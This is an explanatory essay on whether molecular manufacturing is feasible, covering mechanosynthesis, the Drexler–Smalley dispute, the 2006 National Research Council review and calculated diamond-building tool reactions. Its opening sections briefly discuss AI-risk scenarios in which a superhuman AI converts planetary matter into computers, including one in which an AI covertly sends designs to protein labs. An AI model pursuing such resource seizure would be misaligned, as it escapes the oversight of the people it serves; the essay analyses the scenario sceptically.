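# The feasibility of molecular manufacturing as a fast way to turn matter into computers

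## What molecular manufacturing is and what the claim about computers assumes

Molecular manufacturing is a proposed way of making products in quantity, using program-controlled machines smaller than a living cell. The machines would build each product a few atoms at a time by bringing reactive molecules into contact with it at chosen places. No one has built a factory that works this way. From the beginning, proponents have supported the idea by comparing it to living cells, where ribosomes make proteins by joining amino acids in the order that a strand of RNA specifies. Much of the literature uses the name "atomically precise manufacturing" for the same idea or a slightly broader one.

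Molecular manufacturing has drawn attention outside chemistry because some writers on advanced AI use it in their arguments. If molecular machines could make nearly anything from common raw materials, including more machines, a very capable AI might use them to turn ordinary matter into computers within days or months. Whether that could happen depends on chemistry, engineering and the speed of research, and being right about one of these does not guarantee being right about the others.

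### Why position matters

Covalent bonds, in which neighbouring atoms share electrons, hold most molecules together. These bonds are strong, and two ordinary molecules that collide at room temperature usually bounce apart unchanged. For a new bond to form, at least one partner generally needs a reactive group, a part of the molecule whose electrons can readily pair with another atom's. For example, a carbon atom inside a diamond is bonded to four neighbours. Removing one leaves an unpaired electron, which makes the carbon a radical that will bond to many things it touches.

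Molecules in solution meet at random, so a chemist cannot steer individual encounters. The chemist chooses the ingredients, temperature and catalyst, and relies on some sites being more reactive than others. The standard illustration of where this fails comes from K. Eric Drexler, the American engineer who did most to develop the idea of molecular manufacturing. In *Engines of Creation 2.0* (Drexler, 2023), the later edition of his popular 1986 book, he describes a lumpy molecule with a hundred hydrogen atoms on its surface. The chemist wants to replace only the one five up and three across from a certain bump. Stirring in a reagent will seldom work, because the reagent runs into all hundred. If the molecule were clamped and a single radical brought to the chosen hydrogen, the other ninety-nine would be just as reactive as before, but out of reach.

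In solution, heat supplies the energy that two molecules need to get over the barrier to reaction. A machine that holds the molecules can also supply this energy by pushing them together. Drexler (1981) noted in *Molecular engineering*, his first journal paper on the subject, that some enzymes do work on the molecules they hold, and so drive reactions that would not otherwise happen.

All of this requires stiffness. Everything vibrates at room temperature, and a held radical must stray by clearly less than the distance to the next hydrogen, or its position won't determine which hydrogen it reacts with. On a diamond surface that distance is about a quarter of a nanometre (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre). In the 1981 paper, Drexler put thermal vibration in typical structures at a modest fraction of the spacing between atoms. That is fair for stiff solids but not for proteins, because,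 as Drexler says in the book, many of their bonds bend or rotate.

This operation is called mechanosynthesis. It forms or breaks a chemical bond at a chosen site by mechanically positioning the reacting parts. *Nano-solutions for the 21st century* (Drexler and Pamlin, 2013) defines it broadly enough to include the ribosome, so by that definition every living cell already does it. The debate is about mechanosynthesis of diamond and similar solids. *What is a Nanofactory?* describes the cycle. It comes from the Nanofactory Collaboration, a research network that grew out of work by the engineers Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle. A molecular tool, which is a designed molecule carrying one or a few atoms, moves to the build site, the patch of surface under construction. It adds its atoms or removes some, withdraws, recharges and returns. Designers usually assume an ultra-high vacuum, because a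 stray molecule of water or oxygen could react with the tool before it reached the site.

### Chemistry, chips and nanomaterials

Ordinary chemistry can partly get round the hundred-hydrogens problem, and DNA synthesis machines come closest. They anchor the start of each chain to a solid surface, add one kind of nucleotide (one letter of the DNA alphabet), wash away the leftovers, prepare the chain ends and add the next. Each chain has only one place where the next letter can go, so the order in which the letters are added determines their positions, without the machine having to place each molecule. Some chains miss a letter, and longer chains are more likely to contain a fault. The method also makes only chains, since a solid block has thousands of exposed sites and no single end to add to.

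Chip making controls where material goes, but only in bulk. Light passing through a stencil marks a pattern on a silicon wafer, and later steps deposit or strip material wherever the pattern allows. Even the finest of these steps, which deposits one atomic layer at a time, treats the whole exposed surface at once. Transistors are far smaller than they were in 1986, when Drexler complained that each one held trillions of atoms, but two chips of the same design still differ atom by atom. Drexler and Pamlin define a product as atomically precise when every defect-free copy has an identical arrangement of atoms, so chips are not atomically precise.

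Nanomaterials cause the most confusion because they are also called nanotechnology. The US National Nanotechnology Initiative, a federal research programme that began in 2001, defines nanotechnology by size, up to 100 nanometres. Drexler and Pamlin point out that an irregular particle of tens of millions of atoms qualifies. The titanium dioxide in a sunscreen also qualifies, but its success is not evidence for or against the feasibility of machines that place molecules.

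### From one tool to a factory

Drexler's 1981 paper treated a cube a tenth of a micrometre on a side, containing about 10⁸ atoms, as large enough for one logic element and its wiring. A single tool adding one atom per second would need about three years to fill that cube. Manufacturing therefore needs an enormous number of tools, which also have to be made.

Drexler's early proposal was the assembler, which *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) likens to an industrial robot that holds reactive groups and controls exactly when and where they react. An assembler could build a second assembler, and the pair could build two more. By 1992 Drexler had worked out a different arrangement, now called a nanofactory, a fixed plant in which small machines make small parts and progressively larger machines join them. The Nanofactory Collaboration's version might sit on a desktop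 and would need electricity, cooling and a feedstock of natural gas, propane or acetylene. It would make diamondoid, a stiff material with diamond-like networks of strong covalent bonds, mostly of carbon. The group uses the term more broadly, to include carbon nanotubes, silicon carbide and sapphire. The factory itself would also be made of diamondoid, since stiff machines position atoms better than floppy ones do.

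Its members list four capabilities that a nanofactory needs: mechanosynthesis, program-controlled assembly of finished parts, the ability to run both in millions of parallel lines, and software to design it all. They have spent most of their effort on mechanosynthesis.

### Origins, 1959 to 1992

Histories of the subject usually start with a talk that the physicist Richard Feynman gave at Caltech on 29 December 1959. The transcript, *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom* (Feynman, 1960), is mostly about miniaturisation by machining. He imagined remote-controlled hands building a set of hands a quarter the size, those hands building smaller ones, and so on down to a billion tiny lathes that together would use less than two percent of the material in one big lathe. He wanted computers with wires 10 or 100 atoms across. Near the end he said that, as far as he could see, physics did not forbid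 arranging atoms one by one, except in unstable arrangements. A physicist could then make any substance a chemist wrote down, though Feynman expected that chemists would have learned to make everything themselves by then. He did not explain how a machine would form a bond at a chosen spot. He did foresee that small parts would stick together, so that a tiny nut would not fall off its bolt when unscrewed.

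Drexler's 1981 paper started from the opposite end, with molecules that already work as machines. Cells can make any protein whose gene someone writes, so the missing skill was designing proteins that fold into a wanted shape. Chemists could not then predict how natural proteins fold, but Drexler argued that this mattered less than it seemed. Evolution does not select proteins for being predictable, but an engineer can, and a protein of 1,000 amino acids has some 10¹³⁰⁰ possible sequences to choose from. He turned out to be right about this. In a 1988 note he could already cite a protein that William DeGrado and colleagues had designed from scratch, which was far more stable than typical natural proteins of its size.

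The rest of the 1981 argument is weaker. Drexler said that protein machines would build a second generation of machines out of compact, strongly bonded material, and that these could work in vacuum or at extreme temperatures with highly reactive tools. He claimed that anyone who doubts this must believe that protein design will stay infeasible, that complex machines cannot be made of proteins, or that protein machines cannot build their successors. Cells are very good evidence that complex machines can be made of proteins, but much weaker evidence that such machines could build their successors, because no cell makes diamond, as Drexler himself remarks in the book. He acknowledged that his case rested on analogy with nature and past technology rather than on proof.

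Drexler's *Engines of Creation* brought the idea to the public in 1986. It introduced assemblers, which could build almost anything people could design, "including more assemblers". It also sketched a mechanical computer with parts a few atoms wide, which would fit in a box the size of a bacterium along with a billion bytes of storage. Drexler expected these developments to spread across the world within ten to fifty years, or by 2036 at the latest.

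Drexler supplied the calculations later, in his MIT doctoral thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (Drexler, 1991), and then in a textbook, *Nanosystems* (Drexler, 1992). *Nanosystems* covers positional uncertainty, errors, energy loss, mechanosynthesis and computers that work by sliding rods, then presents a design for a whole manufacturing system and discusses how people might develop one. As Freitas and Merkle summarise the design, the system would take in small organic molecules in solution and make a product of about a kilogram in about an hour. Drexler used exploratory engineering, which means working out from known physics what a future machine could do before anyone can build it.

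### The claim about computers

By 1992, Drexler had set out most of what the AI argument needs. In 1981 he estimated that a cubic centimetre of computer could contain at least 10¹⁵ active elements, and reasoned that labour costs could approach zero, even for making more production equipment. The AI argument adds a designer who works much faster than people do.

*The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, uses a prediction by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra as its example. She expects a vast population of superhuman AI agents to develop "truly sci-fi technologies", including molecular nanotechnology, a year or two after they take over invention. A stronger claim, familiar from discussions of superintelligence but not part of Cotra's statement, is that the machines would then multiply and convert the matter of the Earth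 or other planets into computing hardware. The best-known account of how this would begin is Eliezer Yudkowsky's scenario in which an AI sends its designs to laboratories that make proteins to order. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, investigated atomically precise manufacturing rather than other nanotechnology because it knew of arguments that this kind could pose global catastrophic risks.

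The complaint in Epoch AI's essay is that people have thought hard about how good the AIs might be and hardly at all about how difficult the particular technologies are. Splitting the claim into parts makes that second question easier to work on. The claim needs all five of these premises:

1. Positioned chemistry works reliably.
2. People or AIs can build working machines and computers with it.
3. The machines can copy themselves fast, from common materials.
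4. An AI could develop all this in a short time.
5. Slower routes, such as biology or ordinary industry, would not set the pace instead.

Each premise could be true and the next one still false. If each of the five premises has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is about one in three.

If a product needs N placements and each goes wrong with probability p, it comes out perfect with probability (1 − p)^N, or about e^(−Np). For Drexler's logic element of 10⁸ atoms, at one placement per atom, an error rate of one in a million leaves about a hundred faults in every copy, while one in a billion leaves about nine copies in ten perfect. Drexler and Pamlin expect rates well below one in a billion. Cells reach about one in 10¹¹ when they copy DNA, by proofreading, and a good design can tolerate some faults. Even if the chemistry is this reliable,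 it might work only on flat, carefully prepared crystal surfaces and yield patches of diamond that nobody can lift off and fit together. A machine needs parts that shed their heat, slide without seizing and come free, unlike Feynman's sticky nut.

Working machines also need not be able to copy themselves. Chip plants make superb processors, but none has ever made another chip plant. A nanofactory might likewise make excellent processors while depending on ordinary industry for its vacuum vessel, first tools and purified acetylene. Drexler and Pamlin instead assume in their cost estimates that the production machinery is itself one of the products. They list carbon dioxide, nitrogen, water, alumina and silica as inputs, a much wider range than the Nanofactory Collaboration's hydrocarbons. Converting a planet that is mostly iron and silicate rock would require the wider range.

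Speed depends on the doubling time, which is how long a productive system takes to make as much productive equipment as it already contains. Growing from one kilogram to the mass of the Earth takes about 82 doublings. That would take less than three months if each doubling took a day, or about 82 years if each took a year. Neither figure accounts for limits on energy supply, heat removal or digging.

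Even if fast copying is physically possible, it could take decades to develop. In its essay, Epoch AI defends exploratory engineering with the example of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who correctly calculated in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel. The first rocket reached space 41 years later. An AI might greatly shorten such a delay, depending on how far it could replace experiments with calculation. There was little evidence for judging such calculations when the US National Research Council reviewed the field in 2006. Its committee, which the Nanofactory Collaboration quotes, knew of theoretical efficiencies for such systems but of no verifiable experimental results that would support a reliable prediction of feasibility. The Collaboration's members, who are proponents, acknowledge in *Remaining Technical Challenges for Achieving Positional Diamondoid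 Molecular Manufacturing and Diamondoid Nanofactories* that a great many problems must be solved before anyone can demonstrate feasibility.

Even if nanofactories were developed quickly, they might not multiply quickly. The first ones would draw power, cooling and feedstock from ordinary industry, and could grow no faster than it supplied them until they could supply themselves. Ordinary industry might also achieve rapid growth before nanofactories do. Epoch AI's essay cites Damon Binder, who designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and found that it could double on the scale of weeks. If chip plants and robot factories could grow at anything like that rate, the build-up of computers might be well under way before molecular manufacturing contributed to it. The last premise would then be false, though people who worry about a sudden surge in computing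 hardware would still have reason to.

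## Drexler and Smalley on whether machines can place molecules

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, was the best-known critic of the first premise, that positioned chemistry works. He shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, closed cages of carbon atoms, and was a leading advocate of federal spending on nanoscale research. He said that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had started his own work on nanotechnology, but he thought the self-copying assembler at the centre of the book could not exist.

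Smalley made his case in *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, a short article in the September 2001 issue of *Scientific American*. Below the title, he predicted that Drexler's robots would never arrive. Hal Finney (2001), who posted long excerpts to an online mailing list, said that people who already knew Smalley's criticisms would find nothing new. The earlier versions of those criticisms are still worth reading because Smalley was more careful in them.

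### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley began by pointing out that when a bond forms, its strength depends on the position and element of every neighbouring atom, because the electrons that hold atoms together respond to everything close by. He estimated that an ordinary reaction involves five to 15 atoms. Four years earlier, in *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*, an interview with David Pescovitz for the Los Angeles Times, he had said 10 to 20. Each atom can move in three directions, so a machine handling 20 atoms would have to control 60 separate motions.

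From there the argument goes like this:

1. Whether a reaction gives the right product depends on how every atom near the site moves.
2. To get the right product reliably, a machine must control each of those atoms.
3. Controlling an atom takes a manipulator, or finger, of its own.
4. Fingers consist of atoms too, and the reaction happens in a space about a nanometre across, so there is no room for them all.
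5. A finger will also stick to the atom it carries, and often will not release it in the right spot.

Smalley called the lack of room the "fat fingers problem" and the failure to let go the "sticky fingers problem". He said both were fundamental and concluded that self-replicating mechanical nanobots "are simply not possible in our world".

Neither Drexler nor Smalley denied that neighbouring atoms affect a reaction, but that doesn't mean a machine has to control each of them. Smalley wrote that atoms move to minimise the free energy of their surroundings, which means roughly that they settle into the most stable arrangement they can reach. Most of the atoms near a reaction therefore need no steering, because they adjust when something else moves. Drexler later made the same point using Smalley's word "sticky", saying that atoms in a molecule stay bonded to their neighbours, so nothing else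 has to hold them. To place a stiff molecule, a machine sets three numbers for its position and three for its orientation, however many atoms the molecule has.

Ordinary chemistry is good evidence that a reaction doesn't need a separate finger for every atom near the site, because chemists get nearly pure products from many reactions without steering a single atom. But when the molecules are badly chosen, no one outcome is much easier to reach than the others, and pressing them together with a machine may well give the wrong product. So each reaction has to be checked, and no general principle rules them all out.

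In a 2001 rebuttal, *A Debate About Assemblers*, Drexler and seven colleagues argued that the lack of room doesn't matter if an assembler doesn't need a finger for each atom. The Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, where Drexler was a research fellow, posted the rebuttal with a reply to the Harvard chemist George Whitesides, a second sceptic in the same issue of Scientific American as Smalley, according to the Foresight Institute's *IMM responds to critics in Scientific American*. Drexler later cited the rebuttal when he stated that proposed assemblers neither have nor need what he called "Smalley fingers".

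Freitas and Merkle, who helped write it, gave a fuller answer in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. Many reactions have only two reactants, so a surface can hold one while a single finger brings the other. They could already cite an experiment by Ho and Lee that did this with a scanning tunneling microscope, an instrument that images and alters surfaces atom by atom with a probe held less than a nanometre away. The experiment shows that one finger is sometimes enough. They also suggested that, if tools for handling single atoms turned out too bulky, ordinary chemistry could make parts of 10 to 100 atoms and the machine could position those. Smalley thought larger parts made things worse, since they bring more atoms to control. His argument about fingers fails here for the same reason as before, although a larger part does have more places where an unwanted bond could form.

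The sticky fingers objection is better, because the problem is sometimes real. A tool has to bond to whatever it carries, and when it pulls away, the cargo stays behind only if its new bond is stronger than its bond to the tool. Smalley wrote that release would "often be impossible", which is plausible, but he then treated the problem as if it could never be avoided. Freitas and Merkle replied that a great many reactions could work even if some don't.

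A tool can also be designed to release the atom it carries. Stephen Walch and Merkle calculated an example in 1998. Their tool holds a carbon atom by a double bond, and the atom has electrons free to form new bonds. When the tool brings the atom to a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface, the atom bonds to them with no energy barrier. Turning the tool by 90 degrees then breaks half of the double bond, and pulling it away breaks the other half, leaving the atom on the surface. This was a calculation, not an experiment, but it explains how a finger could let go.

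The fat fingers objection applies to gripping atoms one by one with a separate manipulator for each, which Drexler's technical papers had not proposed. In 1981 he wrote of devices that would "move molecular objects", and his later claim to have always meant molecules is accurate for those papers. But the press often described nanotechnology as positioning individual atoms, as Pescovitz did when introducing his interview, so Smalley was attacking something that many readers believed. The sticky fingers objection also applies to positioned reactive groups, but it has to be shown separately for each tool and reaction.

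Smalley had granted much of this in 1997. He told Pescovitz that a bare finger could not build with atoms, but that with a catalyst or enzyme at its tip, "I think you can do it." Forrest Bishop (1997), an engineer defending Drexler on a mailing list, quoted another passage in which Smalley said that above one nanometre the robot assembler "almost certainly will work". In that passage, Smalley placed the difficulty entirely within the cubic nanometre around the reaction, and he was objecting to a *universal* assembler. Bishop answered that Drexler didn't particularly advocate a universal one. If Smalley had kept to these terms in 2001, he and Drexler would have been arguing about the much better question of which tools work.

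### The four letters of 2003

In April 2003 Drexler wrote an open letter to Smalley. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded and chaired, published it online. *Chemical & Engineering News* printed it on 1 December with three further letters. In his introduction to the exchange, *Nanotechnology*, Rudy Baum (2003) described the question as whether devices can position atoms and molecules for precisely defined reactions "in almost any environment".

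Drexler opened by accusing Smalley of misrepresenting him. He wrote that he had proposed guiding reactions by positioning reactive molecules, which needs no fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes also work without them. No proposal included such fingers, he said, so no researcher had worried that they were impossible. He asked Smalley to support an independent scientific review of molecular manufacturing. He also quoted Smalley's remark from 2000 that when scientists say something is impossible, "they're probably wrong".

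Smalley's reply was friendly at first. He apologised for any offence, welcomed the agreement that the fingers he had described could not work, and accepted that a tool like an enzyme or a ribosome could do precise chemistry. He then took the comparison with enzymes literally and asked where the machine would get them, whether it would contain a living cell, and how it would select the right enzyme, hold it in the right position, and detect damage to it. He said that enzymes need water and cannot build anything that water destroys, and that biology makes no silicon crystals, steel, copper, aluminium or titanium. He concluded that a machine limited to biology's chemistry would never make a radio, a laser or a fast memory. If he was right, such a machine could not make conventional computers either.

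The alternative was a machine that worked without water. Water helps give an enzyme its shape, because some parts of the molecule avoid it and others attract it, and it also surrounds and stabilizes charged groups. Smalley asked which liquid Drexler would use instead, or whether he really meant to get the same control with "only dry surfaces and a vacuum". If so, Smalley said, a vast area of chemistry had escaped chemists for centuries, and he asked Drexler to describe it.

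Drexler answered that nanofactories would contain no enzymes, no cells and no roaming nanobots. Their smallest devices would do mechanosynthesis, which he also called "machine-phase" chemistry. Chemical groups fixed beside the reactive one could have the same effects as solvents and catalysts. Holding two molecules in the best alignment would make them collide more than a trillion times a second, speeding the reaction much as a catalyst does. He claimed that suitable molecules would react at megahertz rates, as reliably as the switches in a computer, and cited *Nanosystems* for the analysis. If some arrangement gave the wrong product, the designer would have to change the conditions or choose something else to make.

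He also replied that chemists already make metals, semiconductors, diamond and nanotubes, partly by chemical vapour deposition, in which gases react on a surface and leave a solid behind. This is a good reply to the suggestion that dry chemistry is unexplored. It is weaker support for the claim that a machine could choose the site of each reaction, which was the point in dispute, because vapour deposition coats the whole exposed surface.

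Smalley's last letter was angrier. He complained that Drexler had abandoned the discussion of real chemistry he had led him into. Pushing two molecules together with a robot arm would cause a reaction, he wrote, but usually the wrong one, just as pushing a boy and a girl together doesn't make them fall in love. He had never seen a convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of conditions and products would work reliably. Proper control would need something very like an enzyme, which would need a liquid, and for known enzymes that liquid was water. Since Drexler had supplied no working strategy, Smalley took him to agree implicitly that the idea could not work. Drexler had not said this, and the format did not allow him another reply.

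Smalley ended by describing a recent talk to about 700 school students near Houston, who had written essays beforehand. Of the 30 essays he read, nearly half assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, and most of their writers were deeply worried about what would happen when the nanobots spread. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler. Baum wrote that Smalley feared losing public support for nanotechnology, and mentioned two works that had spread the alarm, Bill Joy's 2000 essay in *Wired* and Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*. Drexler argued that the dangers made vigorous research by the United States and its allies more urgent, and that failing to develop the technology would amount to unilateral disarmament. These concerns may explain why both men were so heated, but they don't affect whether a tool can release a carbon atom.

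By the end, Smalley had accepted that an enzyme-like tool could do precise chemistry, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that the finger problems were fundamental. He never explained why a reactive molecule held in vacuum must fail, and he didn't discuss the carbon reaction, although the magazine had printed a picture of one version of it with the letters. Drexler had accepted that some products would be out of reach, and that developers would have to start with machines working in solution and build several generations from there. He never said how many reactions he could count on, or what could be built with them. He gave only a general answer about redundancy to the problem of errors and broken parts, and referred to his book.

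### Water, and the length of the list

Smalley's claim about water was partly wrong. *Is the Revolution Real*, the Foresight Institute's reply to the letters, cited a 1984 *Science* paper by Zaks and Klibanov, which showed that many enzymes also work in organic solvents without water. A few, including lipase and alcohol dehydrogenase, can act on vapours with no liquid present.

This helps Drexler less than the Institute suggested. An enzyme working in a dry solvent is still a protein that a cell made in water, and the dry solvent does not enable it to make silicon or diamond. Smalley was wrong to say that enzymes need water, but he may have been right that they can't make the materials a computer factory needs. Drexler planned to use other tools for those materials, and whether they would work depends on the individual reactions.

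Smalley's remaining objection, that only a very short list of reactions would work, is his strongest. It applies to what Drexler actually proposed, which was positioning reactive groups, and one working reaction doesn't refute it. A factory that copies itself needs reactions for every material and every kind of surface in its parts, including edges and corners, as well as reactions to make and recharge its tools.

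The blog Soft Machines states this objection more precisely. Its author accepts that machines can work at the scale of single molecules, since cells are full of them, but expects molecular manufacturing to be restricted in the materials it can use. He breaks the placement cycle into basic steps, which include removing a protective cap from the chosen point beforehand and, if necessary, capping it again afterwards. The machine can make only the structures that such steps can reach, even though software can describe any structure, and surface physics limits which steps are possible. Chris Phoenix, research director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, an organisation sympathetic to Drexler, argued with the physicist Philip Moriarty about these limits. Experiments can show how many steps are possible, and some relevant ones date from 2025 and 2026.

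Phoenix also reviewed the letters and concluded that Smalley had "failed to show why MNT [molecular nanotechnology] cannot work as Drexler asserts," according to the Foresight Institute's *CRN published debate shows weakness of MNT denial*. That seems right, but it falls far short of showing that MNT works. Freitas and Merkle argue that one feasible design would prove feasibility, whereas a proof of impossibility would have to cover every possible design. Their logic is sound, but we don't know that a design is feasible if nobody has tried its reactions, and too few had been tried.

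The Foresight Institute goes further in its reply and claims that any major documented error in the theory would by now be well known. But it also complains that the remaining sceptics typically ignore the research literature. If they do, the fact that they haven't published an error is only weak evidence that the theory has none.

### What Congress asked for

Drexler and Smalley were arguing while Congress was making decisions about nanotechnology funding. Smalley had already called nanobots "an impossible, childish fantasy" in a federal report on the social implications of nanotechnology, according to the Foresight Institute's *Richard Smalley derides concept of nanobots*. In 2003 Congress was writing a law to make the national nanotechnology programme permanent. The House version would have required a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible, but in mid-November the blog Nanobot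 (2003) noted that nothing of this requirement remained in the Senate's version.

The 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act became law on 3 December 2003, two days after the letters appeared. It authorised about $810 million for 2005 across five agencies, rising to just over $1 billion for 2008. It also instructed the National Research Council, the body through which the US national academies advise the government, to study the feasibility of "molecular self-assembly" for making materials and devices. In self-assembly, molecules form a structure by themselves, with no machine placing them. *The New Atlantis* (2004), a policy journal that wanted the original study back, complained that the change had made the study useless because chemists had already achieved self-assembly. A neighbouring clause still told the Council to consider safeguards for "self-replicating nanoscale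 machines", although Congress had dropped the question of whether anyone could build them.

The letters came too late to have caused the study's removal. According to *The New Atlantis*, an official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade association, admitted to a reporter that the Alliance had approached Senator John McCain's staff to have the study removed. Mark Modzelewski, the Alliance's president, mocked the idea of a plot. In comments that appear in the Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT*, he said that neither legitimate scientists nor, in the end, Congress had any interest in Drexler's "futuristic sci-fi notions". Smalley's part was probably indirect. He was the programme's most prominent scientist, and he had been saying in public for three years that molecular manufacturing was impossible, which can only have made the study easier to leave out.

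### The 2006 review

After a workshop in February 2005, the Council's committee decided to go beyond self-assembly and ask whether manufacturing systems could build complex, many-part products with molecular precision. Smalley died that October, before the committee reported.

The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) reported that self-assembly already works for materials and for devices of moderate complexity. But simple self-assembly cannot correct faults, so beyond some level of complexity almost nothing is assembled correctly. More complex products need some further kind of control, and the committee introduced Drexler's proposals in that context.

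The committee agreed with Drexler on several points. It wrote that scanning probe instruments had already shown that some site-specific reactions were feasible. It saw no fundamental physical barrier to patterning surfaces at the scale of atoms, and calculated that chip factories would reach that scale in about 40 years if the smallest feature in mass production kept halving every five years. It also recognised that Drexler's arguments used accepted science.

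The committee would not predict how well such factories would work. To make large products, the machines would need very low error rates, very high speed and almost perfect energy efficiency, and the designs called for tools that nobody could yet make. The committee pointed out that a computer model can show that a structure would be stable once built without showing how to build it. It concluded that the range of reactions, error rates, speed and efficiency of these systems could be calculated but not "reliably predicted at this time". Smalley had argued that only a short list of reactions would work, and the committee treated this as an open question. It added that most nanoscale scientists and engineers thought it too early to predict the ultimate capabilities of such systems.

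The committee's 2006 verdict is much better than Drexler's or Smalley's, but it rested on a shortage of experiments, so new experiments could change it. The committee called for basic experimental steps that mattered to the long-term goal and for proof-of-principle studies that would be valuable in their own right. It recommended funding investigators who could link the abstract models to physical demonstrations.

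No funding followed the review, at least at first. The Foresight Institute had already complained that the programme spent nothing directly on Drexler's kind of nanotechnology. Looking back on the review, *The New Atlantis* later reported that this was still true, and that federal research money had not paid even for the exploratory experiments the committee had called for.

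## Calculated reactions for building diamond with positioned tools

Answering Smalley's last objection, that only a very short list of reactions would work, requires examining reactions one at a time. Proponents of molecular manufacturing have done this mostly by calculation and mostly for diamond.

To propose even one reaction, the designer has to specify the molecular tool, including the atoms that fix it to its handle, and the surface, including which surface atoms carry hydrogen. The designer also has to specify the tool's path, because it can arrive upright or tilted and can leave by pulling straight back or by twisting. The designer then calculates how the energy of the whole arrangement changes along that path. The highest point is the barrier to the reaction. The tool might instead bond to the wrong neighbour or pull carbon out of the surface, so the designer has to calculate barriers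 for these rival reactions too. The proposal also needs a way to recharge the tool so that it can be used more than once.

Chemists often give these energies in electronvolts (eV). Breaking a carbon–carbon bond in diamond takes roughly 3.6 eV, while the typical thermal energy at room temperature is only about 0.026 eV. Every additional 0.06 eV of barrier makes a reaction about ten times rarer at room temperature. At 80 K, close to the temperature of liquid nitrogen, an additional 0.016 eV has the same effect. The reliability of a step can therefore depend on small differences in energy, so the calculation has to be accurate enough to capture them.

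### Density functional theory and its errors

Most of the calculations use density functional theory (DFT). Electrons repel one another, so the behaviour of each depends on all the others, and an exact quantum-mechanical calculation is impractical for more than a few atoms. DFT works instead with the electron density, the amount of electron charge at each point in space. In the 1960s, Walter Kohn and his colleagues showed that the density is enough, in principle, to give the exact energy of a molecule in its lowest-energy state. But the formula includes a term for the way electrons avoid each other, which nobody knows exactly, and each version of DFT approximates it differently. B3LYP, a version that appears often in this literature, has a few constants that its developers fitted to measurements on small molecules.

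For reactions like these, B3LYP is typically wrong by 0.1 to 0.3 eV, and it tends to underestimate barriers. If a calculation puts the barrier to an unwanted reaction 0.5 eV above the barrier to the intended one, and the two reactions are otherwise alike, the unwanted one should happen about once in 250 million attempts at room temperature. If the true gap is 0.3 eV, it happens about once in 110,000 attempts, and Drexler's logic element of 10⁸ atoms would have about 900 faults instead of fewer than one. At 80 K, even the smaller gap makes the unwanted reaction rarer than once in 10¹⁸ attempts.

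If the energy gap is large enough, errors in the calculated energies don't matter. In 2005 Damian Allis and Drexler used B3LYP to design a tool called DC10c, which carries two carbon atoms at a time. They calculated that transferring the pair to diamond and similar structures releases more than 1.6 eV on average, and estimated that the transfer would fail about once in 10²⁴ operations at room temperature. If they were wrong by 0.3 eV, the failure rate would still be about one in 10¹⁹. These estimates cover only the kinds of failure they considered.

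A predicted reaction is weaker evidence than an observed one mainly because real atoms can take any route open to them, including routes that nobody thought to calculate. Calculations also usually replace the surface with a small cluster of atoms, assume a perfectly clean tool, and cover far less time than a real experiment. An observed reaction has worked under real conditions, although only for the tool and surface in the experiment.

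### One cycle on a diamond surface

The cycle below combines steps that different researchers calculated separately. The Nanofactory Collaboration's *Annotated Bibliography on Diamond Mechanosynthesis* includes abstracts of most of the studies.

The cycle starts with a diamond surface whose outer carbon atoms all carry hydrogen, which makes them unreactive. The tool for removing hydrogen ends in two carbon atoms joined by a triple bond, and the outer one has an unpaired electron. The US patent *Positional diamondoid mechanosynthesis* (Freitas and Merkle, 2012) describes mounting this group on adamantane, a cage of ten carbon atoms that is the smallest unit of the diamond structure. The outer carbon binds hydrogen much more strongly than diamond does, so when a machine brings it close to a surface hydrogen, the hydrogen moves to the tool.

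Charles Musgrave, Merkle and colleagues calculated in 1991 that this step has no barrier. They used isobutane, a molecule with four carbon atoms, in place of the diamond surface. This substitution seems fair, because Michael Page and Donald Brenner calculated in the same year that a diamond surface holds hydrogen only about 0.04 eV more tightly than isobutane-like molecules do. In 2006 Berhane Temelso and colleagues repeated the calculation with methods more accurate than DFT and again found no barrier. This is the best-supported step in the cycle. The machine removes two neighbouring hydrogens because the carbon pair needs two places to bond.

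The next tool holds the pair of carbon atoms between two germanium atoms at the tip of a small diamond-like cage. The machine lowers the tool until the two carbons bond to the two exposed sites, so the pair is briefly attached to both the surface and the tool. Then the machine pulls the tool away. Carbon bonds less strongly to germanium than to carbon, so the germanium bonds should break and leave the pair on the surface. The designers use this difference in bond strength to deal with Smalley's sticky fingers problem.

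The newly placed carbons still have electrons free to bond. If the next pair of carbons shouldn't attach there, the machine uses a third tool, which holds a hydrogen atom on germanium. Carbon binds hydrogen more strongly than germanium does, so the hydrogen moves to the surface. Temelso and colleagues calculated such reactions in 2007 for silicon, germanium, tin and lead, and concluded that this kind of tool appears feasible.

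All three tools need recharging after use. The one that removes hydrogen is hard to recharge because it holds hydrogen very tightly. In Freitas and Merkle's scheme, a tool with a reactive germanium atom bonds weakly to the spent tip. After the hydrogen is removed, the germanium tool pulls away and leaves the tip reactive again. To recharge the carbon-pair tool, they let acetylene (two carbons with a hydrogen on each) from a hot gas attach to the empty tip, then remove both hydrogens. Each tool therefore depends on other tools that also need recharging.

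### The first carbon-pair tools

Merkle and Freitas published the germanium design in 2003, along with variants that use related elements. The Nanofactory Collaboration describes it as the first complete proposal for a tool that would put carbon atoms at chosen places on a diamond surface. Merkle and Freitas calculated with DFT that such tools should be stable in vacuum and hold the carbon pair firmly enough at room temperature, but they had not yet calculated what happens when a tool meets a surface.

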